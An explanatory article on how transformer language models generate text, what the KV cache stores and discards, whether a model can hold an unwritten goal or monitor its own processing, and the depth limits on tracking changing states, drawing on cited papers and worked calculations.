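# Goals, self-monitoring and the KV cache in transformer language models

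## What does a transformer do when it writes a token, and what would a layer above that be?

A transformer language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on transformers. At each step, the network takes in the text so far and gives a probability for every piece that could come next. A program then picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Researchers and commentators disagree about what survives from one run to the next. If only the text survives, it is hard to see how a model could adopt a goal mid-conversation without writing it down, or have any access to how it arrived at its earlier words. If some of its internal computation survives too, both become possible, but experiments would still be needed to show whether real models do either. Much of the disagreement concerns the key-value cache,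 or KV cache, which holds intermediate results in memory while the model writes.

### One step of generation

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by assigning a probability to each candidate. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly coincide with words, but one German sentence in the textbook has 27 tokens for 12 words. Given the phrase "So long and thanks for", a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Drawing a token from these probabilities is called sampling. If the program draws "all", it appends the word and runs the network on the longer phrase, for which "the" is the most probable next word at 0.77. The model's input now includes its own output as well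 as the user's text. Some programs always take the most probable token, while others choose partly at random, so two replies to the same prompt can diverge at the first different draw.

A forward pass is one run of the network, from input to probabilities. In an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) divide the transformer into an input encoding, a stack of blocks and a language modeling head. The input encoding looks up a vector, a list of numbers, in a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and adds information about the token's position in the sequence. The vector had 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer. Each position in the text has its own vector and its own column of computation, which runs through 12 blocks in a small model and 96 or more in a large one. The residual stream is the vector that travels up the column. Every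 block reads from it and adds its result to it. The stream mostly represents the current token near the bottom of the column and usually represents the token that should follow near the top.

The first step in a block is attention, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate why this is needed with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where a useful vector for "it" has to contain something about the chicken. At every position, the block multiplies the current vector by three matrices learned in training to produce a query, a key and a value. The query describes what kind of information would be useful at this position, the key describes what kind of information the position has to offer, and the value is the information itself. To process "it", the block compares the query at "it" with the key at every position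 up to and including that one, and closer matches get higher scores. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the block multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. If "chicken" had a weight of 0.6 and "road" 0.3, the sum would consist mainly of the value from "chicken", with some from "road". Each block runs several of these attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. The original transformer had eight per block, and the intuition is that different heads can specialise in different relations between words.

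The chicken sentence also shows a limit: the model works from left to right, so no position can use information from a later one. When the model processes "it", the word "tired" has not yet appeared, and the sentence could still end in "too wide", which would make "it" refer to the road. The vectors at "it" may therefore contain something of both readings. The model does not revise them when "tired" appears, so any ambiguity that gets resolved is resolved at "tired" or later.

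The second half of the block is a feed-forward network, which handles each position separately. It expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original design), applies a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result back to its original size. Its weights are the same at every position but differ from block to block. Attention is therefore the only part of the network that moves information between positions. After the last block, the language modeling head turns the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then samples a token from these probabilities, and the loop starts again.

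### Reading a prompt and writing a reply

The same network processes the prompt and the reply. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the computer can work on every position at once, block by block. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) calls this phase prefilling. The reply has to be generated one token at a time, because the input at each new position is the token the program has just sampled. In this decoding phase, each forward pass adds a single column. An example program in Hugging Face's *Caching* documentation shows the difference. Its first call to the model passes in the user's whole message, and every later call passes in one new token along with the keys and values from earlier calls. The program can reuse those keys and values because later tokens don't change them.

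A transformer does the same computation whether it is reading a text or generating it. The blogger nostalgebraist illustrates this in *information flow in transformers* with the sentence "Fido is a dog": one can run the network on "Fido", then on "is", then on "a", or on all three in parallel, and get the same results at each position. This equivalence is a large part of the transformer's appeal because it makes training fast. Older recurrent networks had to work through a text word by word even in training. A transformer in training receives the true preceding text at every position, so a single pass over a document yields a prediction for each of its tokens. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), this recipe has stayed remarkably consistent across most major models. The equivalence also means that a program could discard all the stored keys and values after each token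 and recompute them by running the network over the whole text again, which would be slow but produce the same output.

### The dispute

One side takes that last fact to mean that the model restarts at every token. Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, writes that after each token the whole model runs again with its intermediate states "completely wiped". He compares it to a person who must write down one word every ten seconds and then forget everything about the problem except the words on the page. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) makes a more technical argument that the cache is a convenience, carrying no information beyond the residual stream. This would make the cache redundant, but it doesn't support Lunt's claim, because the residual stream is itself internal computation. The other side holds that the model reads back its own past computation. *LLMs as High-Dimensional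 Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the keys and values as the system's internal state, which determines the next state once a token has been sampled. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics* (2026) calls them an exact internal state in the engineering sense. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* goes further and calls doubts about information flow through the cache "misconceptions".

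Some of this is a disagreement about what "the model" refers to. In *Winter Garden*, Sloan takes it to be the forward pass. On that definition, the model ends with every token and a new one begins, even though the new one reads from the old. If the model also includes the loop and the stored keys and values, it is one process that lasts as long as the reply. The choice of definition doesn't settle the practical question, because a new forward pass could still pick up a goal from an earlier one.

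### Where a goal could persist

An aim could persist in a running model's weights, in the text, or in the activations, which are the internal vectors the network computes from the text.

Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. In a set of course slides, Vassar College (2025) distinguishes pretraining, which changes the weights, from prompting, which changes only the context and the activations. A goal in the weights is therefore a disposition, such as a tendency to be helpful or to avoid certain subjects. It is present in every conversation and shows whenever something in the text triggers it. It cannot store anything that came up earlier in the conversation, because the conversation does not change the weights.

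A goal in the text is an instruction or a note. Most chatbots have a system prompt, a passage that the operator's software adds before the user's message without showing it to the user, and which might tell the model to answer concisely. The model can also write such notes itself, in a to-do list or in its reasoning tokens, the text that many models produce before an answer and that users often do not see. The goal lasts as long as the words remain in the context, where each forward pass can use it. Lunt's amnesiac could pursue a long project this way if the notes were good enough.

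Whether a goal can persist in the activations is contested. Suppose a user asks for a detective story, and in the first paragraph the model selects the gardener as the thief. No sentence in the text reveals this choice, and the weights do not store it, since the next story will have a different thief. If the choice still shapes the clues for several pages, the reason could be that vectors at an early position represent it and later positions read them through attention. That would be a persistent goal-state, meaning an internal representation of an aim that influences computation at many later positions. Alternatively, each forward pass might work out again, from hints already in the text, that the gardener is the most likely culprit, and a reader could not tell from the story which had happened.

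In principle, an experimenter can tell whether a goal is in the weights, the text or the activations, because each calls for a different test. Retraining changes a disposition in the weights. Deleting a sentence from the context removes a goal that exists only there. To test for a goal-state in the activations, the experimenter alters the vectors without changing the text and checks whether later behaviour changes. In practice the cases overlap, because the network computes its activations from the text using the weights. An instruction in the prompt will normally produce activations that represent it, and trained habits affect how much the instruction influences behaviour compared with everything else in the context.

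### Two meanings of "metacognitive layer"

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. A metacognitive layer would be whatever in a model represents the model's own processing and uses that representation to report on or steer that processing. The term is slightly confusing because "layer" in machine learning usually means one of the stacked blocks.

People who ask whether a model has such a layer may have in mind a separate component that takes the rest of the network as its input and monitors it. The standard transformer design doesn't include one. The only parts Jurafsky and Martin list are the input encoding, the blocks and the language modeling head, and the blocks all have the same structure. The top block is "above" the others only in that it runs after them.

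They may also mean a function that ordinary blocks have learned to carry out. Block 40 reads a residual stream to which blocks 1 to 39 have already added their results. With the right weights, it could in principle detect when those results don't point firmly to one answer, and add a vector that makes "I'm not sure" more probable. It would then be monitoring other blocks without having a special component for doing so. We can't tell from the network's design whether training has produced such weights, so we can only find out by experimenting on trained models.

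The function also comes in degrees. *Latent Introspection* (2026) defines introspection as the ability to report accurately on one's own internal states, where the report depends causally on those states and nobody without special access could have made it. The causal condition is important for a language model because its training text contains many expressions of uncertainty, which it could repeat in the right places without any self-monitoring. *Latent Introspection* distinguishes this ability from second-order metacognitive monitoring, which would be a stronger claim. Control is a further step, since a model might detect something about its own processing but be unable to act on it.

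A transformer's architecture determines which information can reach which position, and training determines whether the model learns to use it. An argument from the architecture can therefore show that a capacity for goals or self-monitoring is impossible, but it cannot show that any particular model has one. Lunt's claim that the intermediate states are wiped is about the architecture, so anyone can check it against the design. Whether a given chatbot keeps an aim in mind over a long task also depends on what that chatbot has learned.

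### What "it only predicts the next token" describes

Next-token prediction accurately describes a language model's output and its pretraining objective, but not how the model computes its predictions. People often object that a model only predicts the next token, which seems to leave no room for goals or self-monitoring. Every forward pass does end in probabilities for a single next token. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large collections of text, scores those probabilities. At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example above, if the true word is "all", at 0.44, the penalty is 0.82 (with natural logarithms); if it is "that", at 0.08, the penalty is 2.53. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty. Two networks that gave the same probabilities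 would receive the same penalties, even if one relied on stock phrases and the other on a detailed representation of the situation in the text. Today's chatbots have also gone through later stages of training, which Jurafsky and Martin list as instruction tuning, preference alignment and reinforcement learning for reasoning.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls the reply "a confusion of levels" and argues by analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction. The analogy counters the claim that a simple objective must produce a simple mechanism. It gives no reason to believe that a model has goals or monitors its own processing, because optimisation can also produce shallow tricks.

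Plain next-token training can lead a model to carry information well before it has any use for it, as it would have to do with the identity of the thief. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, grant that one could reasonably expect the vectors at each position to contain only what helps with the very next token, but the training objective does not enforce this. The penalties add up over the whole sequence, and later positions read from earlier ones through attention. If the vector at position 10 contains something that lowers the penalty at position 50, training strengthens the weights that put it there, even when it doesn't help predict token 11. The model also uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it needs at one position can appear at others where it serves no purpose.

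## What does the KV cache store, and what does it leave out?

For every token in the context, the KV cache stores the key and value vectors that each block computed at that token's position. Later positions can draw on an earlier one only through these vectors. Anything else the network computed at the earlier position affects later tokens only if it influenced a key, a value or which token the program sampled.

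### How a block makes a key and a value

When the residual stream enters a block, the block first normalises it. In most current models this means dividing the vector by the root mean square of its components, so that its overall length no longer matters, and then multiplying each component by a number learned in training. The block then applies its key and value matrices to the normalised vector, and rotates the key by an amount that depends on the token's position. If h is the residual stream entering the block, p the position, R the rotation and Wₖ and Wᵥ the two matrices, the formulas in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* amount to:

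key = R(p) · Wₖ · norm(h)

value = Wᵥ · norm(h)

The rotation encodes word order. It splits the key into pairs of numbers and turns each pair through an angle proportional to p. In a head with 256 numbers and the most common setting, the first pair turns by one radian per token and the last by about 1/9,300 of a radian. The block rotates its queries in the same way, so the match between a query and a key depends on how far apart the two tokens are as well as on their content. Values are not rotated. Some models add further steps. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, also normalises the queries and keys themselves, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

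In the first block, h contains only the token. In every higher block, it also contains what the lower blocks brought in from earlier positions, so the entry for a word depends on all the text before it. To save time, some systems compute the cache of each document in a library separately and join the caches when a user asks a question. *InfoFlow KV* explains that the joined cache therefore lacks all the interactions between documents, and that the program has to recompute some of the tokens in their full context to restore them.

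### The size of an entry

Gemma 3-4B has 34 blocks. Each has four key-value heads, with 256 numbers per key and 256 per value, and each number takes two bytes. One token therefore needs

2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 139,264 bytes,

or about 136 KB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value and the last 2 counts bytes. The residual stream at one position in one block has 2,560 numbers and takes 5 KB. The token itself takes far less. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so 18 bits are enough to say which one it is, and the cache entry is some 60,000 times larger than that.

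Two features of Gemma 3-4B shrink the cache. Each block has eight query heads but only four key-value heads, so two query heads share each set of keys and values, which halves the cache. The model also has five local blocks for every global one. A local block attends only to the latest 1,024 tokens, so the program can drop its older entries. Only the model's five global blocks then hold keys and values for those older tokens, which take up 20 KB per token instead of 136 KB. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the whole cache takes up about 0.74 GiB, compared with 4.25 GiB if all the blocks were global.

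Gemma 4 goes further by using the same vector for the value and the unrotated key in the global blocks of its larger models. Rotation then changes only a quarter of the key's numbers. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) puts the saving in the global blocks at 37.5%, which matches storing the rotated quarter twice and the rest once. Its two smallest models also share one block's cache among several blocks. Model software doesn't always take advantage of such designs. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) found no existing program that avoided storing the numbers shared by keys and values twice, and reports that avoiding this duplication cuts the 31B model's global cache from 2.50 to 1.67 GiB at 32,768 tokens.

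All these savings are part of the model's design, and training adapts the weights to them. Operators can also shrink the cache of a finished model by storing each number with fewer bits or by evicting (deleting) the entries that seem least useful. Both methods change the vectors that later positions read, so they can change the output.

### What the network discards

In an online guide, Raschka follows the prompt "Time flies" through text generation. The first forward pass computes keys and values for both words in every block and produces probabilities for the third word. If the program then samples "fast", the cache still covers only the first two words, because the program chose "fast" after the pass had finished. The next pass processes "fast" and adds its keys and values to the cache.

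The model doesn't use the query for "fast" after that pass, because the query only collects information for its own position and later positions have their own queries. The model also discards the attention weights, which determined how much "fast" drew on "Time" and how much on "flies". A later position can therefore read the result of earlier attention but has no direct record of where the information came from.

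A feed-forward network's output can enter the KV cache only through the keys and values of later blocks, so the number of blocks above it matters. Block 10, for example, computes its keys and values before its own attention and feed-forward network have added anything to the residual stream, so its feed-forward output can reach the cache only in block 11 and above. Some of that output may still be lost. Each block of Gemma 3-4B turns a normalised vector of 2,560 numbers into 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers, so at least 512 independent directions in the vector have no effect on that block's cache entry. Another block, with different matrices, may store what this one misses.

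The last block has no block above it, so its output never enters the cache. *AnchorKV* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for rebuilding a deleted cache without computing that output or the vocabulary scores derived from it. The rebuilt cache is still identical to the original.

The cache also leaves out the output probabilities. If the model gave "fast" a probability of 0.51 and "away" 0.48, the next pass receives the word "fast" but no record that the two were close. The cache may still hold indirect evidence of this, because the vector that enters the last block usually represents the likely next tokens already, and the last block makes a key and a value from it. These can reflect that both words were likely, but not which one the program then drew. The new column starts from the row for "fast" in the embedding table, and the vector at the top of the previous column is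 not used again.

### Where the randomness comes from

Given the weights, the cached keys and values at a position are a fixed function of the tokens up to and including that position, which Magarshak (2026) states as a lemma in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*. The only random step is sampling, which happens outside the network, and its result enters the network as an ordinary token. Two conversations with the same tokens so far therefore have the same cache until a different token is sampled in one of them. If a model can hold a choice that it has not written down, the tokens so far must determine that choice too.

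One can also recover the text from the cache. Magarshak's argument uses the keys of the first block, which depend only on the token and its position. Different tokens have different embeddings, and only an exceptional key matrix would map two of them to the same key, so these keys identify each token in turn. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for the network's internal vectors in general, showing that different texts lead to different vectors. They ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two texts with the same vectors, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations.

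The text and the cache therefore carry the same information. Magarshak concludes from this that a new entry, given everything already in the cache, can add no more information than the new token does. For a model choosing, in effect, among 10 to 20 equally likely tokens, that is 3.3 to 4.3 bits on average. In Gemma 3-4B, the entry takes up 1.1 million bits, and anyone with the weights could have computed the rest of its contents from the text.

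### Rounding errors

The same text doesn't always produce exactly the same cache. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that this can change which token the model picks when the top probabilities are close. The order of addition varies for reasons unrelated to the conversation. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of the variation in online services to server load. A busy server processes more requests together, and the grouping affects the arithmetic.

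The differences start out tiny, but once one token changes, the text that follows diverges. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises tests on 12 combinations of hardware and settings in which the program always took the most probable token. Reasoning models' outputs diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens, and accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%. After the first changed token, the caches differ because the texts differ.

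A model also adds numbers in a different order when it runs with a cache than when it runs without one. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared the two on three models and 700 school mathematics problems. With 32-bit numbers, it found no differences in the tokens produced. With the 16-bit numbers that most systems use, it reports that all 31,500 pairs of runs diverged. Something besides rounding probably differed between those runs, because the average gap between the two sets of probabilities was about a hundred times larger than in the paper's own follow-up test with 16-bit numbers, where only about 1% of tokens changed.

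Li and colleagues found that processing the same text in two pieces instead of one, with no other change, shifted a small model's output scores by up to 1.25, enough to multiply a token's odds by about 3.5. When they deleted the cache and rebuilt it with the additions in the original order, the scores did not shift. Rounding errors are thus the only thing in a cache that the tokens and weights do not determine. They persist because later positions read the stored vectors with the errors included, but they are accidental products of the hardware's arithmetic.

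### Running a model without its cache

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* tested whether a model needs its cache. Six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, including Gemma 3-4B, each generated 30 tokens from the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in simple terms," first with a cache and then without one. Without the cache, the network processed the whole text again for each new token. Both runs always used the most probable token. Each model produced the same 30 tokens in both runs, but the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

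The test was small, with one prompt and 30 tokens, but its result is expected from the network's design. Li and colleagues have since confirmed the principle by deleting and rebuilding the caches of nine models on 441 test texts. Every continuation matched the original exactly.

The paper also makes the wider claim that the residual stream in any single block is a complete state of the model, so one 5 KB vector per token could replace 136 KB of keys and values. This is true for predicting the next token. If a program has saved the vectors that enter block 17 at every position, blocks 17 to 34 can compute their own keys and values from them and produce the final probabilities.

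The paper demonstrates this by running a model with 30 blocks on two questions, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?" In each trial, the experimenters replaced the vectors from the France question at one block with those from the Australia question. The model answered "Canberra" every time, with exactly the same probabilities as in the original Australia run. No other result was possible, because everything above the swapped vectors was now the same as in that run.

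The claim fails one token later. After the program samples a token, the new column has to start at block 1, and in blocks 1 to 16 it needs the keys and values of all earlier positions. The vectors saved at block 17 can't supply them directly, because each lower block computed its keys and values from the residual stream at that stage, and a transformer has no procedure for running its blocks backwards. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues could in principle recover the text from the saved vectors, but the program would then have to run the model on that text from the beginning.

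*AnchorKV*, which shares three of its four authors with the earlier paper, shows what the single-vector scheme requires. Using a saved vector directly in higher blocks, without running the blocks in between, gave the wrong reconstruction in all 34 checks where the test applied. To get the right keys and values for every block, the program has to save the vector that enters the first block and run the blocks on it again. In these models that vector is essentially the token's row in the embedding table, so saving it is an indirect way of saving the token, and rebuilding the cache from it means running the model on the text.

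A program could avoid the rerun by saving the residual stream at every block, but in Gemma 3-4B this would take 170 KB per token, more than the keys and values themselves. Li and colleagues propose saving it at only some blocks and rerunning the ones between. In their example with eight blocks, if the program saves vectors at the first and fifth, it has to rerun six. This uses less memory but takes longer. With a text of about 32,000 tokens and one saved vector per token, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 6.3 seconds to resume a conversation, compared with 0.13 seconds when its cache was still in memory.

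The earlier paper's method of recomputing keys and values block by block also failed on Gemma 3-4B, because it ignored the windows and position rules of the model's local blocks. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing. Li and colleagues fixed this by saving each token's position along with its vector, which takes four more bytes, and applying the correct rotation in each kind of block. This reproduced the keys and values of every block exactly, so the failure came from a fault in the first method and was not evidence that the cache holds extra information.

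### An optimisation and a state

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* concludes that the cache is a speed optimisation "and nothing more". Pakniyat argues in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics* that this view misses the cache's role as an internal state, and gives a two-part proof. First, adding a token leaves the vectors at all earlier positions unchanged. Second, the cache and one new token are enough to compute both the next-token probabilities and the next cache, without the earlier text. The cache therefore meets the control theory definition of a state, which is a summary of the past sufficient to compute what comes next. Unlike the fixed-size state of a recurrent network, the cache grows with every token.

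The paper also calls the cache a "minimal" summary, but the proof doesn't establish this. The list of tokens would work equally well and is far smaller, though the program would have to redo the computation.

Both descriptions of the cache are correct. It adds no information to the text in the sense that someone with the weights and enough time could work out its contents from the text, but those contents need not be visible there. For example, the expression "17 × 23 =" determines the number 391 without displaying it. If a network works out the product at the equals sign, the keys and values there can represent 391 before any digit of it appears, and later positions can read it from them. Lunt claims that a model's intermediate states are wiped after each token. Even in a program that does delete them, the next pass rebuilds the same vectors at the equals sign before later positions read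 them, so the claim matters less than it seems to.

A running model responds to the stored vectors, and the text affects it only through them, so changing the cache can change the output even when the text stays the same. Li and colleagues tested several ways of evicting entries on a task in which a model finds a particular passage in a long prompt. The model scored 94% with its full cache and 0% with only the most recent entries, although the prompt was the same. Other methods chose what to keep more carefully, and the best of them matched the full cache. In the swapping experiment, the prompt was about the language of France, but the model answered "Canberra".

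## How can a result computed at one token reach later ones?

The blocks and positions of a transformer form a grid, with a column for each position in the text and a row for each block, starting with block 1 at the bottom. Every forward pass adds a column on the right and fills it from bottom to top. Within a column, results travel up the residual stream. Attention carries them to later columns, but only along the same row. For example, block 5 at a new position reads the keys and values that block 5 computed at earlier positions, but not those that other blocks computed.

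### The one-way rule

Each block computes its keys and values before adding its output to the residual stream, so a result from block 5 at one position enters the cache only from block 6 upwards. At later positions, blocks 6 and above can read it, but blocks 1 to 5 cannot. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the hidden paths through such a network as going only "up" or "right". The result can get back to the lower blocks only through the sampled token, which is chosen from the top block's output at one position and becomes the input to the first block at the next.

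During generation, block 1 at the second word cannot read the top block's vectors for the first word, even though they are already in memory. The blog post *information flow in transformers* explains that the design rules this out to allow parallel training. If block 1 at the second position needed the top block's results from the first, it could not run until every block at the first position had finished. The third position would likewise depend on the second, and training would be as slow as it was with recurrent networks.

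A result from a later block can be more elaborate because more computation has gone into it, but the rule leaves fewer blocks at later positions that can use it. In a model with 34 blocks, 30 blocks at every later position can build on a result from block 4, but only two can build on a result from block 32.

### A four-block example

Suppose a model with four blocks reads "The capital of France lies on a river called the". The next word should be "Seine". A real model may split up the computation differently, but the same rules apply.

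1. At "France", block 1 reads "capital" from an earlier position and combines it with "France". Block 2 uses the combination to find Paris, and adds a vector for Paris to the residual stream. Blocks 3 and 4 make their keys and values from a stream that now contains Paris. Blocks 1 and 2 had already made theirs, so their entries at "France" do not contain it.
2. At "river", blocks 1 and 2 can find the words "capital" and "France" in the cache, but not Paris. Block 3 can read Paris from the "France" column. Its feed-forward network combines Paris with "river" and adds a vector for the Seine.
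3. At the last "the", block 3 can read Paris but not the Seine, because block 3 at "river" made its key and value before it found the Seine. Block 4 reads the Seine from the "river" column, and the language modeling head gives "Seine" a high probability.
4. The program samples "Seine", and the token enters the next column at block 1. If the text goes on to name the sea that the river flows into, all four blocks can work on that. Without the token, only block 4 could have built on the Seine.

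In step 2, the model could also have computed Paris again from the same two words, in blocks 1 and 2 of the "river" column, and produced the same output.

### Counting the routes

Suppose a result has to climb n blocks and move m positions to the right. It can make these moves in any order, so the number of routes is

C(m + n, n) = (m + n)! / (m! · n!).

A result can move one block up and two positions across by C(3, 1) = 3 routes. It can climb and then jump two positions, jump two positions and then climb, or jump one position, climb, and jump one more. The number of routes grows quickly with distance. In Gemma 3-4B, a result that climbs the 33 blocks from the bottom row to the top and also moves 100 positions across has about 1.8 × 10³¹ routes.

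These routes allow earlier computation to reach later tokens, and a vector high in the grid can combine many differently processed versions of the same earlier result. But the number of routes depends only on the shape of the grid, so an untrained network with random weights has as many as a working chatbot of the same shape. A trained model might use only one direct jump. Routes also share vectors wherever they cross, so capacity does not grow in proportion to the number of routes. No route leads from a higher layer to a lower one.

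### Holding a state and updating it

Keeping a fixed goal takes little computation. In the detective story, suppose that block 12 represents the gardener as the thief at position 40. Blocks 13 to 34 at every later position can read this from the same cached vectors. Each position reads the original entry, and reading doesn't change it, so the choice is as accessible to these blocks at position 4,000 as at position 41. Some models also have local blocks, which can attend only to recent tokens (the latest 1,024 in Gemma 3-4B). Once the original entry is outside that window, later positions have to use the global blocks or a more recent copy, and each copy sits at least one block higher than the one it came from.

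Tracking a state that keeps changing is harder. Suppose a text describes a series of swaps among five cups, one of which has a ball under it. The arrangement after each swap depends on the arrangement before it. If block 1 works out the arrangement after the first swap, the column for the second swap can't read that result below block 2, the column for the third can't read the next result below block 3, and after 34 swaps the model has no blocks left. Lunt makes this point about GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 with 96 blocks. His example is the Collatz rule, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number with three times itself plus one. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1, and he argues that a model can't give that figure as its next token unless it has memorised the answer. One step per block is only a rough limit, since a block performs many operations and some problems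 have shortcuts. A longer prompt doesn't raise the limit, because it adds columns but no blocks.

Replacing a goal is easier than updating one. If the user writes "make it the butler instead", a later position only has to find the most recent choice, and doesn't have to calculate the new thief from the old. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such tasks into four levels, which correspond to ways of changing a variable in a computer program. The paper reports results for small transformers, with 275 million parameters, that were trained on problems with 8 to 256 assignments and tested on up to 64,000. It also reports results for four frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) without any special training.

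| Kind of change | Example | Small transformers trained on the task | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4 | Learned it, but got worse on longer sequences | Strong |
| Overwrite | x = 2 | Learned it, but got worse on longer sequences | Strong |
| Change from the old value | x = x + 5 | Got worse on longer sequences | Fell to chance on long inputs |
| Swap | x, y = y, x | Did not fully learn even the training lengths | Fell to chance on long inputs |

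The "long inputs" in the last column had between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, did well on write-once problems, reached about 90% on overwriting and was at chance on swaps at every length. This order of difficulty fits the grid. The small models' trouble with write-once problems does not fit it, because a single read can retrieve a fixed value at any distance. That failure must come from what the models learned, and it varied with how they encoded word order. Models with rotary encoding maintained their performance up to about ten times the training length, while those with no position encoding got worse as soon as inputs exceeded the training length.

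Pretrained models also did much better on a problem when it was presented in the format of a well-known long-context test than as a series of changes to spreadsheet cells, although the underlying steps were identical. Some of their errors therefore came from failing to recognise the task rather than failing to track the state.

To see how common the harder kind of tracking is in real programs, the paper counted the steps at which changing a value could affect the final result. There are few such steps in write-once and overwriting problems, because most values never reach the result, and many in counting and swapping problems. For a standard collection of short Python functions, the counts peaked at both extremes, so ordinary code requires both holding values and updating them.

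### What a fixed number of blocks can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, summarise the main limit on a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input. With a fixed number of blocks, it can solve a problem on inputs of any length only if the problem is in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve if their gates can take majority votes. The theorem assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to represent positions and average over the whole text.

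Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, which allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. If the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can track the five cups through texts of every length. Complexity theorists generally assume that they differ, but *Applicative theories can count* (2026) still lists proving it as an open problem.

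*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* uses the same assumption to place transformers among its four levels, and their place depends on numerical precision. With fixed precision, transformers with ordinary softmax attention can solve write-once problems of any length and, in the simplest model of their arithmetic, no others. If only the attention sums have higher precision, they can also solve some, but not all, overwriting problems. The paper's new theorem covers an idealised transformer whose attention splits its weight evenly among the best-matching positions and whose precision grows with the logarithm of the length. This transformer can solve every problem on the first three levels. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the only fourth-level problems it can solve are those already on the third.

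Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a limit that needs no unproven conjecture. Their task is a chain of L look-ups, in which the answer from one table determines where to look in the next. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, so the model reads the last table before it can know which row it will need. Since no position can see later text, the columns over that table can't prepare the right answer. A network with L blocks fails at the task when

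heads × numbers per head × bits per number ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is the length of the prompt. With one more block, a very small network can do it. So can a network with a single block, if it writes out L intermediate answers.

The proof shows that depth matters, but its bound is far too weak to apply to any real model. For two blocks, the exponent is 1/256, so a prompt of a million tokens gives a threshold of about 1.06. The product on the left is 32,768 for Gemma 3-4B with 16-bit numbers.

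### Shortcuts

All these limits concern inputs of unlimited length. For a fixed length, a network can often shorten a chain of steps by doing parts of it in parallel. In the cup game, swaps 1 and 2 together amount to a single rearrangement, which a network can work out without knowing where the cups started. It can combine swaps 3 and 4 at the same time, and then combine the two results. Eight swaps take three rounds this way, and 1,024 swaps take ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps.

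Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that transformers can carry out this method for any task with a fixed number of possible states. For an input of n tokens, their construction needs

4 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 blocks,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A network with 34 blocks could therefore follow about 128 changes, and one with 80 blocks about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 for 32 blocks and 440,000 for 80, which leaves out the rounding.) The proof assumes the same idealised attention, precision that grows with the logarithm of the length, and blocks that can select parts of the residual stream before normalising it. It shows that suitable weights exist, which doesn't mean that training will find them.

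A similar result covers graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a chain of links joins two points. Solving it resembles reasoning through a series of implications. A network with 32 blocks could solve it for up to 128 points. But the construction requires some attention heads that can look ahead in the text, which chatbots don't have. It also requires n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, or about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points.

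Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds the shortcut for rearrangements. They trained transformers of different sizes on 100 million sequences of permutations of five objects, and recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. The results for models with 6 to 24 blocks fit the formula

blocks = 4.8 · log₂(length) − 15.8,

so about five more blocks doubled the length a model could handle. The coefficient of 4.8 is close to the 4 in the theoretical construction. Making the vectors wider helped much less. In models with six blocks, doubling the width added only about seven tokens.

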